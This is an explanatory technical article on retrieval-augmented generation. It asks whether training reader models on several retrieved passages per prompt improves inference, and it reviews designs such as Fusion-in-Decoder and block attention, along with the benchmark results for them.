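# Multi-context prompting in fine-tuned language models: whether reading several retrieved passages at once improves inference

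## What it means to give a model one retrieved passage or several

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system finds text related to a question, and a language model then writes the answer with that text as input. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They wanted models to have an external store of knowledge that people could inspect and revise. Multi-context prompting is RAG in which the model receives several retrieved passages at once. Developers can also train a model on examples that each contain several passages, in the hope that it will draw better inferences than a model trained on one passage per example. This is hard to test, because a model given more text also has more chances to find the answer stated outright, without needing to infer it.

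A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one) given the text so far, and it writes by choosing one token after another. The text it starts from is the prompt. Without retrieved text, the model draws its knowledge from its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, and adding retrieved text to the prompt gives it a second source of information.

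### The question about the Oberoi family

*RAFT* (Zhang, Patil and colleagues, 2024), a paper on training models to answer from retrieved text, includes an example with one question and three passages. The question is which city has the head office of the Oberoi family's hotel company. One passage describes the Oberois as an Indian family famous for its hotels, through The Oberoi Group. Another is about a hotel in central Jakarta that The Ritz-Carlton Hotel Company operates. The last gives the answer, Delhi, as the location of The Oberoi Group's head office.

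In this literature, a passage is a short piece of text, often about 100 words, that a search system returns for a question. The passages on the family and on the Delhi office are gold passages, since each contains the answer or a fact needed to reach it. The Jakarta passage is a distractor, meaning that it does not help answer the question. It is a hard distractor, more likely to mislead a model than a passage on an unrelated topic, because it mentions a hotel company and a city. A model that matched only on those would answer "Jakarta".

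A program called the retriever picks passages from a large collection, and a language model, called the reader, answers from them. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, built the retriever that Lewis and colleagues later adopted. Its collection is the English Wikipedia, cut into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words. One neural network turns each passage into a list of 768 numbers, and a second does the same for the question. The dot product of the two lists (the sum of their pairwise products) measures how well the passage and question match. Training raises this score for a question and a passage that answers it, and lowers it for other pairs. Such a retriever can match "bad guy" with "villain", which a keyword search would miss because the two share no words.

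The k passages with the highest scores are the top-k, and the developer chooses k. Many systems then add a re-ranker, a slower model that processes the question and each passage together and sorts the passages again. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (Oche, Folashade and colleagues, 2025) gives three to five as an example of how many passages finally reach the reader model.

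### One passage per training example, or several

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on examples of a particular task. For a reader, one example consists of a prompt, with the question and some retrieved text in it, and the answer that the model ought to give. The training program computes how probable the model finds that answer and shifts the weights so that the probability rises. In symbols, it minimises

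−log p(answer | passages, question)

summed over all the examples.

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *RA-DIT*, provide a clear case of training on one passage at a time. They retrieve several passages for each question and turn every one of them into a separate example. Write q for the Oberoi question and c₁, c₂ and c₃ for the passages on the family, the Jakarta hotel and the Delhi office. The method yields three examples:

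c₁ + q → Delhi

c₂ + q → Delhi

c₃ + q → Delhi

Training on several passages would put the same material into one:

c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + q → Delhi

A single-context model is a reader trained on examples with one retrieved passage in each prompt, while a multi-context model is trained on examples with several passages in each prompt.

Single-context and multi-context training differ in more than prompt length. In two of the three single-context examples, the word "Delhi" appears nowhere in the prompt. Lin and colleagues accept this deliberately because they want the model to ignore a wrong passage and rely on its weights instead. But c₁ is a correct passage with half of the evidence, and in single-context training it looks much the same as a passage with none. Each question also gives three single-context examples but only one multi-context example, so two models trained on the same questions have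 not necessarily had the same amount of training.

Putting several passages into a prompt usually just means joining them together. *Retrievable Gradients* (2026), for example, joins the passages for each question into one string in a fixed order. What the model has to produce varies more. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the target text quotes the sentence that ties the family to The Oberoi Group, then the sentence on the Group's head office, and then concludes that the city is Delhi, rather than giving only the answer. A model may improve after this kind of training because of the written-out reasoning, so a comparison has to hold that reasoning constant to isolate the effect of the number of passages.

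### Passages in training and passages at test time

The number of passages per prompt can be set separately for training and testing, but studies often change both together. Suppose a single-context model answers test questions from one passage, a multi-context model answers them from ten, and the second scores higher. The multi-context model may have learned to read several passages better, or it may have scored higher only because it had nine more passages in which to find the answer, in which case the single-context model would have gained as much from them.

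The obvious remedy is to keep the test prompt the same and vary only the training. Izacard and Grave (2020) did this in *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering* with Fusion-in-Decoder, a reader that encodes passages separately and combines them when it writes the answer. They trained versions on 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100 passages and gave every version 100 at test time. Zhang and colleagues first varied the number of distractors in training while testing on the top three passages, then varied the number of test passages as well.

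Testing both models with ten passages can understate the single-context model's ability, because it wasn't trained on such prompts and may fail on the format when it could have handled the inference. Testing both with one passage has the opposite fault, because the multi-context model then has nothing to combine. The most informative experiment tests each model at several passage counts, but this takes more test runs, and many papers omit it.

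Other papers mix the two counts for good reasons, because their aims are different. *REFRAG* (2025), which aims to make RAG faster, gives a fine-tuned LLaMA model one passage and its own models eight in one comparison. This is suitable for studying speed, but the scores don't show the effect of training on several passages. Lin and colleagues train their model on one passage per prompt. At test time, they run it once for each of several passages and average the predictions, giving more weight to passages that the retriever scored highly. Several passages therefore influence the answer, but each prompt contains only one. *Retrievable Gradients* changes only the maximum context length, from 1,536 tokens in training to 2,048 at test time.

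The content of the training passages matters as well as their number. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) put eight documents in every training prompt and vary whether none, four or all eight come from the question's own field, such as law or health. They then test each model with documents that support the right answer, documents that support a wrong one, and no documents. They hypothesize that training a model on prompts with plenty of relevant text leads it to store less of that information in its weights. If so, a multi-context model could become better at using passages but worse at answering without them, and a test that always supplies good passages would miss the second effect.

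### The claim and the objection to it

The case for training on several passages rests on three premises.

1. Several passages contain more of the evidence that a question needs than one passage does.
2. A model that reads the passages together can use the relations between them.
3. Fine-tuning on several passages at a time teaches the model to do this.

Retrieving more passages almost by definition brings more evidence, since the top five passages include the top one. Karpukhin and colleagues measure a retriever by its top-k accuracy, the share of questions for which at least one of the k passages contains the answer. For a given retriever, that share cannot fall as k grows. A coverage gain is the accuracy a reader gains because a gold passage is more likely to be in the prompt. Top-k accuracy overstates coverage for the Oberoi question, which needs two passages. It counts the question as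 covered once the Delhi passage is retrieved, even if the passage that connects the family to the company is missing. Needing two passages also makes full coverage rarer. If a retriever finds each of two gold passages for 80% of questions, and the two successes are independent, it finds both for only 64%.

A model can also gain accuracy by using the relations between passages. It may need to notice, for example, that The Oberoi Group in one passage is the company whose head office appears in another. A combination gain is accuracy gained by joining facts that no single passage contains together. Other relations could help too. Two passages may confirm or contradict each other, or one may be older, and a model that weighs these relations could gain something that neither better coverage nor joining facts would supply. Izacard and Grave argued in 2020 that models which generate their answers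 are good at combining evidence from multiple passages, because accuracy rose as they added passages. But better coverage alone would also raise accuracy.

The premise about training is the least secure of the three. Only multi-context training can reward a model for connecting two passages, but it equally rewards anything else that makes the right answer more probable, including copying the most likely-looking city name. Models may also have learned to connect passages before fine-tuning, since predicting the text of long documents involves connecting a name in one paragraph with the same name three paragraphs later. If so, fine-tuning on several passages might teach little beyond the format of the prompt.

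One objection to using several passages is that the extra ones distract the model. A retriever ranks passages by estimated relevance, so each further passage is generally less likely to be gold than the one before it. If the Oberoi question has only two gold passages, going from one passage to ten might add the missing link, but it will certainly add at least eight passages that are not needed. *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (2023) addresses this problem and argues that training can reduce it. The objection also applies to single-context models. If the only passage such a model receives is the one about the Jakarta hotel, it has no gold passage to offset the distraction.

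### The datasets and the scores

Five collections of questions recur in the experiments. The first two consist mostly of questions that one good passage can answer. The other three are meant to contain multi-hop questions, which should need facts from two or more passages.

- Natural Questions holds real, anonymised Google queries. Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Questions*, had annotators mark the answers on Wikipedia pages, and released 307,373 training examples.
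- TriviaQA contains about 95,000 questions and answers by trivia enthusiasts. Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *TriviaQA*, gathered the supporting documents afterwards, so the questions do not borrow their wording from the evidence.
- HotpotQA has 112,779 questions by crowd workers, who looked at two Wikipedia paragraphs and had to ask something that required both. In its "distractor" setting, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, mix the two gold paragraphs with eight distractors.
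- 2WikiMultiHopQA is the work of Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*. They generated 192,606 questions from templates and the database Wikidata, each with ten paragraphs. One asks for Abraham Lincoln's maternal grandfather, which takes two facts: who Lincoln's mother was, and who her father was.
- MuSiQue chains simple questions into about 25,000 harder ones with two to four steps. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, ask, for instance, what currency people use where Billy Giles died: Belfast, hence Northern Ireland, hence the pound sterling. Each question comes with 20 paragraphs.

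The last two are still current, and *ConRAG* (2026) describes both in detail. It reports that MuSiQue's validation set has 2,417 answerable questions, of which 1,252 have two steps.

Yang and colleagues call the item that connects two paragraphs a bridge entity. In the Oberoi question, it is the Oberoi Group. However, a question with a bridge entity does not necessarily require both paragraphs. Only one of the three passages that Zhang and colleagues print mentions a head office, and that passage also contains the word "Oberoi", so a reader could answer "Delhi" from it alone.

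Trivedi and colleagues built MuSiQue to exclude such shortcuts. Let p be the chance that a model gets any one step right, and r the chance that it gets the last step right without the earlier ones. If the steps are independent, working through all k of them succeeds with probability at most pᵏ. At p = 0.9 and two steps, that is 0.81, so the shortcut is more likely to succeed whenever r is higher. They therefore look for questions where r is below pᵏ. In practice, they delete the earlier answer from a later step ("in which city does ___ have its head office?") and drop the combination if a trained model can still answer. With just its three printed passages, the Oberoi question would probably fail this test.

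Two scores appear throughout, both defined in *SQuAD* (2016), an earlier reading test. Exact match (EM) is the share of answers identical to an accepted answer after a program removes differences that do not matter. Izacard and Grave, for example, strip capitals, articles, punctuation and extra spaces. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If the accepted answer is "Delhi" and the model writes "New Delhi", exact match is 0. Half of the model's words are right (precision 1/2) and it has all the words of the accepted answer (recall 1), so F1 is 2 × 1/2 × 1 ÷ (1/2 + 1), or about 0.67. When there are several accepted answers, the highest F1 counts. Neither score measures how the model reached its answer, so a model that copies the only head office in the prompt gets the same full marks for "Delhi" as one that connects the family to the company.

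## How a model can read several passages, separately or together

A model has to combine information from two passages to connect the Oberoi family with a head office in Delhi. The four main designs differ in where this happens. The simplest puts all the passages into one prompt. Another encodes the passages separately and combines them while the model generates its answer. The other two give the model one passage per prompt, and a program then either averages the probabilities or picks the best answer.

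### Averaging the probabilities

Lewis and colleagues built the original RAG system on averaging. Their reader runs once for each retrieved passage, and the system combines the results:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ_z p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

Here x is the question, y an answer and z one of the top-k passages. The weight of a passage, p(z | x), is e raised to the power of its retriever score, divided by the sum of these values over the top-k passages so that the weights add up to 1. p(y | x, z) is the probability that the reader assigns to the answer when z is the only passage in the prompt. The formula is approximate because it ignores passages outside the top k.

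The system retrieved five or ten passages per question in training, but each prompt held only one, so its reader counts as a single-context model. Averaging still changes what the reader learns, because training minimises the negative logarithm of the weighted sum of the passages' answer probabilities. If two equally weighted passages give the right answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.5 and the loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. In RA-DIT, Lin and colleagues turn each passage into its own example, which would give two losses, −ln 0.9 and −ln 0.1, or about 0.11 and 2.30. Most of that loss comes from the passage that doesn't help. With averaging, one good passage keeps the loss low, and each passage influences the update in proportion to its share of the sum, here 90% and 10%.

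Shi, Min and colleagues (2023), in *REPLUG*, applied the same kind of average to existing models without changing their weights. They averaged because the models of the time could not fit many passages into a prompt. With ten passages, the score of OpenAI's model Codex on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, rose from 68.3% to 71.4%. The lower score is without retrieval, so the comparison doesn't show that averaging is better than one long prompt. Lin and colleagues average the same way after fine-tuning.

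Some invented numbers show the limit of averaging. The Delhi passage alone is enough to answer the original Oberoi question, so suppose instead that the company had an unrelated name, Group X. Passage A states that the Oberoi family owns Group X and mentions no city. Passage B lists three hotel companies with their head offices: Group X in Delhi, Group Y in Mumbai and Group Z in Jakarta. A reader might give these probabilities:

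| Prompt (all numbers invented) | Delhi | Mumbai | Jakarta | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage A alone | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Passage B alone | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Average with equal weights | 0.25 | 0.425 | 0.15 | 0.175 |
| A and B in one prompt | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

From A alone, the reader can only guess at a large Indian city, and B alone gives it three candidates but no evidence for choosing between them. A weighted average can't exceed its largest input, so no choice of weights can raise Delhi above 0.30. Mumbai has a higher probability than Delhi in both of the first two rows, so its average is higher whatever the weights are. Each run reduces a passage to probabilities for possible answers. "Group X" isn't a possible answer, so the one useful fact in A is lost before the averaging starts.

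Averaging can do better when each passage partly supports the right answer. If passage A gave Delhi 0.40 and Mumbai 0.50, while passage B gave Delhi 0.40 and Jakarta 0.50, Delhi would have the highest average without ranking first in either prompt. Averaging weighs the passages against each other, but it needs each passage to provide some evidence on its own.

Averaging token by token offers a way around the limit. Lewis and colleagues tested two versions of their system. RAG-Sequence averages the probabilities of complete answers, while RAG-Token averages the probabilities of the next token, chooses one, adds it to every prompt and repeats. Shi and colleagues also average token by token. Suppose the reader writes out its reasoning and has got as far as "The family owns Group X, whose head office is in". This text is now in every prompt, so the prompt with passage B contains the missing link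 from passage A. If the probability of Delhi is then 0.95 with B and still 0.20 with A, the average is 0.575 and Delhi is the most likely next token.

When Lewis and colleagues' reader wrote a quiz clue naming two novels, one passage had most of the influence at the start of "The Sun Also Rises" and another at the start of "A Farewell to Arms". RAG-Token wrote such clues better than RAG-Sequence did. On Natural Questions, where the short answers leave no room for intermediate steps, RAG-Token scored 44.1 EM and RAG-Sequence scored 44.5.

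### Picking the best answer

A system can also collect candidate answers from separate passages and have another model choose one, instead of averaging. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes a system of this kind, DeepMind's GopherCite, which answers a question and supports the answer with a word-for-word quote from a web page. Its reader is a fine-tuned version of Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters.

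To make training examples, Menick and colleagues prompted Gopher for answers with quotes. They kept those that human raters found plausible, meaning a reasonable reply to the question, and supported, meaning the quote was enough to verify the answer. They used 5,151 of these for fine-tuning. In a third of the examples, the prompt contained only the document that the quote came from. In the rest, it contained that document and up to four other top Google results, in shuffled order. If each total from one to five documents was equally likely, about 47% of all the examples had a single document.

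GopherCite was therefore trained on a mixture of single-context and multi-context prompts, though each target answer quoted just one document, even when the prompt contained five. The extra documents gave the model practice in finding the right source, but it was never trained to quote two sources that together support an answer. Menick and colleagues acknowledge that some claims need several pieces of evidence, which a single quote can't provide.

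At test time, the system retrieves up to ten pages and cycles through them, showing the reader as much as possible of one page for each sample. It draws more samples than there are pages, so the reader answers from some pages more than once. A reward model, which is a language model with 7 billion parameters, then scores every answer. Menick and colleagues trained it on 33,242 comparisons between two answers to predict which one people would prefer. Its input includes the quote but not the rest of the page. The user sees the answer with the highest score.

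Human raters judged answers to 115 queries from Natural Questions and 121 requests for explanations from ELI5, a Reddit forum. The table gives the percentage of answers they found both plausible and supported. The second model in each pair was also trained with reinforcement learning to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

| Questions and model | First answer | Answer picked by the reward model |
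|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, fine-tuning only | 50.4 | 80.0 (of 64) |
| Natural Questions, with reinforcement learning | 60.9 | 74.8 (of 64) |
| ELI5, fine-tuning only | 36.4 | 57.9 (of 64) |
| ELI5, with reinforcement learning | 46.3 | 66.9 (of 16) |

The 90% confidence intervals extend about 6 to 8 points either way, so the gains from picking are well beyond sampling error on both sets of questions. For comparison, the human annotators' answers and evidence in Natural Questions scored 83.5.

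Part of the gain comes from covering more pages, since the first answer draws on one page while the 64 samples draw on all the retrieved pages. This makes it hard to tell how much comes from the reward model choosing well. Menick and colleagues also varied the number of samples, the size of the model and the rule for declining to answer, but none of these tests isolates the effect of the number of documents per prompt, in training or at test time. GopherCite is good evidence for picking among several answers, but it does not show whether the multi-document examples helped.

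Using the reward model to pick one sample would not solve the Group X problem either. A sample based on passage B might guess Delhi and quote the line about Group X. Another might guess Mumbai and quote the line about Group Y. Neither quote mentions the Oberoi family, so the reward model would have no good basis for scoring Delhi higher.

### Joining the passages while writing

The other two designs rely on attention, the part of a language model that moves information between tokens. The model holds a list of numbers for each token and updates it in a series of layers. In each layer, it computes a query, a key and a value for each token, which are also lists of numbers. It compares a token's query with the keys of other tokens, turns the matches into weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to compute a weighted sum of the values. Information from "Group X" in a passage can then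 reach the token for "company" in the question.

Some models have an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which attends to the encoder's results as it writes the output. In Fusion-in-Decoder, a reader that Izacard and Grave introduced, the encoder processes each passage separately, along with its title and the question. The system then joins the encoded passages end to end, and the decoder attends to the whole sequence.

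The decoder receives a list of numbers for every token in every passage, which contains far more information than a few probabilities for possible answers. It can therefore still use "Group X" from passage A. In principle, an early layer of the decoder can take in "Group X" from A, and a later layer can use it to find Delhi in B. The encoder can't help with this step because it processes B without access to A, so it has no basis for marking one of the three companies as more relevant than the others.

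### One prompt, and what it costs

When all the passages are in one prompt, the model can use earlier passages while it processes later ones. If A comes before B, the model can already treat Group X as the family's company when it processes B. In most current language models, tokens attend only to earlier text, so the model can't use B while it processes A. It can use both when it processes a question at the end of the prompt.

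Reading passages jointly takes more computation, because attention compares pairs of tokens. For k passages of L tokens each, separate encoding needs about k × L² comparisons, while a joint prompt needs about (k × L)², which is k times as many. Izacard and Grave used 100 passages of up to 250 tokens, which need up to about 6 million comparisons per layer when encoded separately and 625 million when encoded together. Doubling the number of passages doubles the comparisons for separate encoding and quadruples them for a joint prompt.

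With averaging and picking, the computation needed to read the passages also grows in proportion to their number. Shi and colleagues argue on these grounds that their method takes no more computation than one long prompt. This is reasonable for reading the passages, but not for writing the answer. To average over ten passages, the system has to run the model ten times for each token of the answer, so long written reasoning takes a lot of computation. GopherCite with 64 samples has to generate 64 complete answers.

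The quadratic growth also matters less in practice, because attention is only part of a model's work and most of the rest grows in proportion to length. In *Towards Generalization of Block Attention via Automatic Segmentation and Block Distillation*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the time an ordinary model takes to produce its first token rose from 509 milliseconds at 8,000 tokens to 6,971 at 64,000. Eight times as much text took about 14 times as long, whereas purely quadratic growth would have made it take 64 times as long.

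A bigger saving comes from storing the keys and values computed for each passage in a KV cache and reusing them, since popular passages come up for many questions. In an ordinary prompt, a passage's keys and values depend on all the earlier text, so the system has to compute them again whenever the passage follows a different one. If the system encodes each passage alone, it can compute them once and use them anywhere. Ma, Wang and Lan (2024), in *Block-Attention for Efficient Prefilling*, cut the wait for the first token of a 32,000-token prompt from 3,638 milliseconds to 45 when all the passages were already stored.

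### Whether passages need to attend to each other

These savings gave engineers a reason to test how encoding passages separately affects accuracy. In block attention, a method from Ma and colleagues, each passage is a block whose tokens attend only to each other. The final block, which contains the question, can attend to all the blocks, and so can the answer. This applies the idea behind Fusion-in-Decoder to models without a separate encoder.

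Two models started from a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The training data included general instructions and 20,000 questions from TriviaQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, each with ten passages. One model trained with full attention only, while the other trained on every example with both full attention and block attention. Accuracy here is the percentage of outputs that contain an accepted answer.

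| Model and test condition | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested with full attention | 73.2 | 74.8 | 61.5 | 75.8 |
| Same model, tested with block attention | 42.9 | 42.1 | 48.3 | 66.5 |
| Trained both ways, tested with block attention | 72.2 | 72.3 | 60.4 | 75.1 |
| Trained both ways, tested with full attention | 73.6 | 75.2 | 62.2 | 76.2 |

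Performance drops severely when a model uses block attention without being trained for it, especially on the two multi-hop datasets. Training recovers nearly all of the loss even though the passages still can't attend to each other, so most of the drop must come from the unfamiliar format rather than the lack of attention between passages. Ma and colleagues write that the remaining gap between the two training methods is at most 1%, but in their results it is 2.5 points on HotpotQA.

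The last two rows give the cleanest comparison because they use the same weights and passages and differ only in attention. Letting the passages attend to each other adds 2.9 points on HotpotQA and 1.4 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. It also adds 1.8 on Natural Questions and 1.1 on TriviaQA, where most questions need only one passage. The gains are small, and on average only slightly larger on the two datasets designed to require combining facts. Since models can answer some HotpotQA questions from one passage, these figures could understate how much attention between passages helps on questions that need two.

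Li and colleagues found that this training doesn't carry over well to other material. On the multi-document questions in LongBench, a set of long-text tests, the model from Ma and colleagues scored 34.3 with block attention, while the model it was trained from scored 42.1 with full attention. Li and colleagues instead used distillation, training the block-attention model to bring its predictions closer to those of an unchanged full-attention model. They also added special tokens at the start of each block, because models had trouble using information there.

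They applied this to four models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. On the multi-document questions, the trained models scored between 0.1 and 1.2 points lower with block attention than with full attention. On LoCoMo, a test about long conversations, the average gap was about 1.5 points for multi-hop questions and 0.9 for single-hop questions. These newer models showed much the same pattern as those in the earlier experiment.

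An older experiment, *FiE* (Kedia, Zaidi and Lee, 2022), found a much larger difference. Its reader has no decoder and selects its answer from the words of the passages. In the basic form, no token takes in information from more than one passage. Kedia, Zaidi and Lee added ten tokens that attend to all the text in every passage, and every passage can attend to them. With 100 passages, this raised the score on Natural Questions from 48.0 to 54.9 EM and increased computation by about 10%. When only one summary token from each passage could attend to the other passages' summary tokens, the score was 51.5.

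Natural Questions seldom requires joining facts, so much of this gain probably came from comparing candidate answers across passages. Consistent with this, Kedia and colleagues also found that their extra tokens added 6.9 points when the reader scored all candidate answers on a common scale, but only 3.2 when it scored each passage's candidates separately.

The two sets of results are consistent. Kedia and colleagues compared a reader that never combines information across passages with one that does. A model using block attention always combines it, at the latest when it processes the question and writes the answer. A reader seems to need to combine the passages at some stage, but after suitable training, doing so late lowers its score by only a point or two, or at most about three.

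Kedia and colleagues also tried simply joining ten passages into one input. This scored 41.6, against 49.1 for their own design with ten passages. The result is weak evidence against long prompts because their base model had only ever processed 512 tokens at a time, and they suspect that its makeshift handling of later positions caused the low score.

Engineers are still trying to recover the remaining points while reusing the stored passages. *CacheRepair* (2026) adds a separate network that predicts corrections to the stored keys and values, and leaves the main model unchanged. *Decoupled Attention Fusion* (2026) selects a few important tokens from all the documents and recomputes the attention among them. *SAFE-KV* (2026) encodes the documents again from a chosen point onwards. In its tests, reuse was exact for up to four documents and got worse at sixteen, where the repair recovered 96%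 to 100%. The harm from separate encoding may therefore grow with the number of passages, so a loss that is small with ten passages, the number in the training data of Ma and colleagues, may not be small with fifty.

### When several prompts do better than one

Joint reading is not always more accurate, partly because a long prompt exposes the model to more distractors. Liu, Yavuz and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Uncertainty and Using Post-fusion as Fallback Improves Retrieval Augmented Generation*, compared one prompt containing five passages with five prompts containing one passage each. The second method, which they call post-fusion, picks the most common answer. They tested Llama 2, ChatGPT and GPT-4, without fine-tuning, on questions, drawn from three datasets, that the models couldn't answer without retrieved text. They ran every test twice, once with the passages as retrieved and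 once with a gold passage guaranteed to be among them.

Separate prompts had higher exact match than a single prompt in 16 of the 18 comparisons, though often by less than a point. On Natural Questions with the passages as retrieved, ChatGPT scored 38.3 with separate prompts and 34.5 with a single prompt, while GPT-4 scored 37.7 and 36.9. When a gold passage was guaranteed, GPT-4 scored higher with a single prompt (41.9) than with separate prompts (39.7). The single prompt's main weakness was that models answered "unknown" too often. ChatGPT did so on 19.9% of the Natural Questions items even though a gold passage was in the prompt, compared with 7.4% with separate prompts.

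Voting can fail when several passages lead to the same wrong answer and outvote a single gold passage. Liu and colleagues found that even when the right answer was among the candidates, the vote chose a wrong one 12% of the time with five passages and 22% with fifty. Combining the methods worked better than either alone. The model first received one long prompt, which the system split up only if the answer was "unknown". This raised GPT-4's score to 41.5 on Natural Questions as retrieved, though some of that gain may come from the second attempt. All three datasets consist mainly of questions that one passage can answer, so using separate prompts did little harm.

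Wang, Ma and Kumar (2025), in *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, split much longer prompts. They retrieved whole Wikipedia pages, grouped them into windows, and gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) the window with the best matches first. If the model found no answer there, it received the next window. Windows of 60 pages worked best. For comparison, they also tested single prompts of 50, 100 and 200 pages, of which the 100-page prompts scored highest.

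| Dataset | One prompt of 100 pages (EM) | Successive windows (EM) | Average pages read in windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 57.2 | 57.8 | 76.8 |
| TriviaQA | 83.9 | 83.9 | 65.2 |
| HotpotQA | 51.8 | 52.0 | 70.4 |

Accuracy is practically the same, so the advantage is that the model reads about a quarter to a third fewer pages. With 60 pages in a window, both gold pages for a HotpotQA question will often be in the same prompt, where the model can combine them as usual, so the HotpotQA result doesn't show that splitting is harmless for multi-hop questions.

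The method depends on the model recognising when a window does not contain the answer, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was bad at this. When none of the windows contained the answer, it still gave one 54.3% of the time, and adding worked examples to the prompt did not help significantly. When Wang and colleagues reversed the order, so that the model had to reject an average of 3.8 windows before it reached a useful one, accuracy fell considerably. Better judgement would fix this problem but not the one with Group X. If passages A and B were in different windows, even a model with perfect judgement would correctly report that neither window contains the answer, and the system would never arrive at Delhi.

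## Models trained on few passages compared with models trained on many

How well a reader handles several passages depends on its training as well as its design. To measure what the training contributes, researchers would train two copies of a model, one on single passages and the other on ten at a time, and test both copies on one passage and on ten. The base model, the questions, the retriever and the amount of training would stay the same. The result would be four scores, shown here with invented numbers:

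| | Tested with 1 passage | Tested with 10 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on 1 passage | 40 | 44 |
| Trained on 10 passages | 38 | 50 |

A study that changed both counts together would compare 40 with 50 and report a gain of 10 points. If s(a, b) is the score of a model trained on a passages and tested on b, the gain splits into two parts:

s(10, 10) − s(1, 1) = [s(1, 10) − s(1, 1)] + [s(10, 10) − s(1, 10)]

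10 = 4 + 6

Adding nine passages to the prompt raises the score by 4 points for a model that never trained on such prompts. Only the other 6 points come from training. The multi-context model scored 38 with one passage, so it has become slightly worse at reading a single passage. If it had scored 46, it would have been 6 points better on both kinds of prompt, probably because it had become better at reading in general.

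Even the 6 points may partly reflect familiarity with the format rather than better inference. One way to check is to give the single-context model a little extra training on prompts with ten passages. If the gap closes quickly, most of it was probably due to the format.

### Fusion-in-Decoder, from 5 to 100 passages

In 2020, Izacard and Grave ran part of this comparison, including the extra training. They first raised the number of passages in training and testing together. Going from 10 to 100 passages added 6% on TriviaQA and 3.5% on Natural Questions, whereas most models that copied answers from the passages did best with 10 to 20. Since both counts changed, these gains combine the effects of training on more passages and having more text at test time.

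They then gave every version 100 passages at test time and varied only the training. The columns marked "extra" show the same models after 1,000 more training steps on 100 passages. All scores are exact match.

| Passages in training | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | Natural Questions, extra | TriviaQA, extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37.8 | 58.1 | 45.0 | 64.2 |
| 10 | 42.3 | 61.1 | 45.3 | 63.6 |
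| 25 | 45.3 | 63.2 | 46.0 | 64.2 |
| 50 | 45.7 | 64.2 | 46.0 | 64.3 |
| 100 | 46.5 | 64.7 | – | – |

On Natural Questions, the model trained on 5 passages starts 8.7 points behind the one trained on 100, and extra training recovers 7.2 of those points. On TriviaQA, the gap is 6.6 points, and the extra training recovers 6.1. This training took 1,000 steps, compared with 10,000 for the original training. The recovery looks like adaptation to the format, with the decoder quickly learning to divide its attention among 100 passages instead of 5.

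The 1,000 extra training steps covered twice as many passages as the original 10,000 steps. Each step uses 64 questions, so the original training, with 5 passages per question, covered 10,000 × 64 × 5 = 3.2 million passages, counting repeats. The extra training, with 100 passages per question, covered 1,000 × 64 × 100 = 6.4 million. The model could have learned a real skill from that much text. The experiment shows that a reader doesn't need all 10,000 steps on 100 passages to use them well, but it doesn't show whether the model quickly learned a new skill or only adjusted to a change of format.

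Izacard and Grave reached 46.0 on Natural Questions with 147 hours of GPU time, compared with 425 hours for training on 100 passages throughout.

The table contains no model trained on a single passage. Accuracy falls fastest when the number of training passages is already small. On Natural Questions, going from 100 training passages to 25 lowers accuracy by 1.2 points, while going from 10 to 5 lowers it by 4.5. A model trained on one passage might do worse still, since its decoder would never have been trained to choose between passages. It is unknown whether 1,000 steps of further training would recover the lost accuracy. The table also leaves out tests on few passages, so it doesn't show whether training on 100 makes a model worse at reading five.

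### The number of passages and the share that are gold

Lower-ranked passages are less likely to be gold, so training on the top 100 instead of the top 5 increases the number of passages and lowers the share that are gold. Akimoto, Takeoka and Oyamada (2024), in *Context Quality Matters in Training Fusion-in-Decoder for Extractive Open-Domain Question Answering*, separated these two factors by building prompts with exact numbers of gold passages and distractors.

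They used a small Fusion-in-Decoder model and kept only questions with at least 64 distractors and several gold passages (3 for Natural Questions, 10 for TriviaQA). To count as gold, a passage had to contain the answer, and a trained reader had to be able to find it there. They trained three models for each setting and averaged the scores. These are some of the results on Natural Questions, in exact match:

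| Passages in training | Tested on 2 (1 gold) | Tested on 6 (3 gold) | Tested on 21 (1 gold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (1 gold) | 87.9 | 93.3 | 48.2 |
| 6 (3 gold) | 82.4 | 96.2 | 20.4 |
| 21 (1 gold) | 84.3 | 89.2 | 62.9 |

The scores for 2 and 21 passages approximate the four-cell comparison, with two passages in place of one. Each of these prompts has exactly one gold passage, so the extra passages don't improve coverage. Training on 21 passages instead of 2 raises the score by 14.7 points when the test prompt also has 21 passages and lowers it by 3.6 points when the test prompt has 2. On TriviaQA, the corresponding changes are a gain of 9.9 points and a loss of 2.2.

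Training on more passages per prompt does not by itself raise scores. When given 21 passages, the model trained on 6 scores 20.4, while the model trained on 2 scores 48.2. Three of the six passages in the 6-passage model's training prompts contained the answer, so training did little to make it selective.

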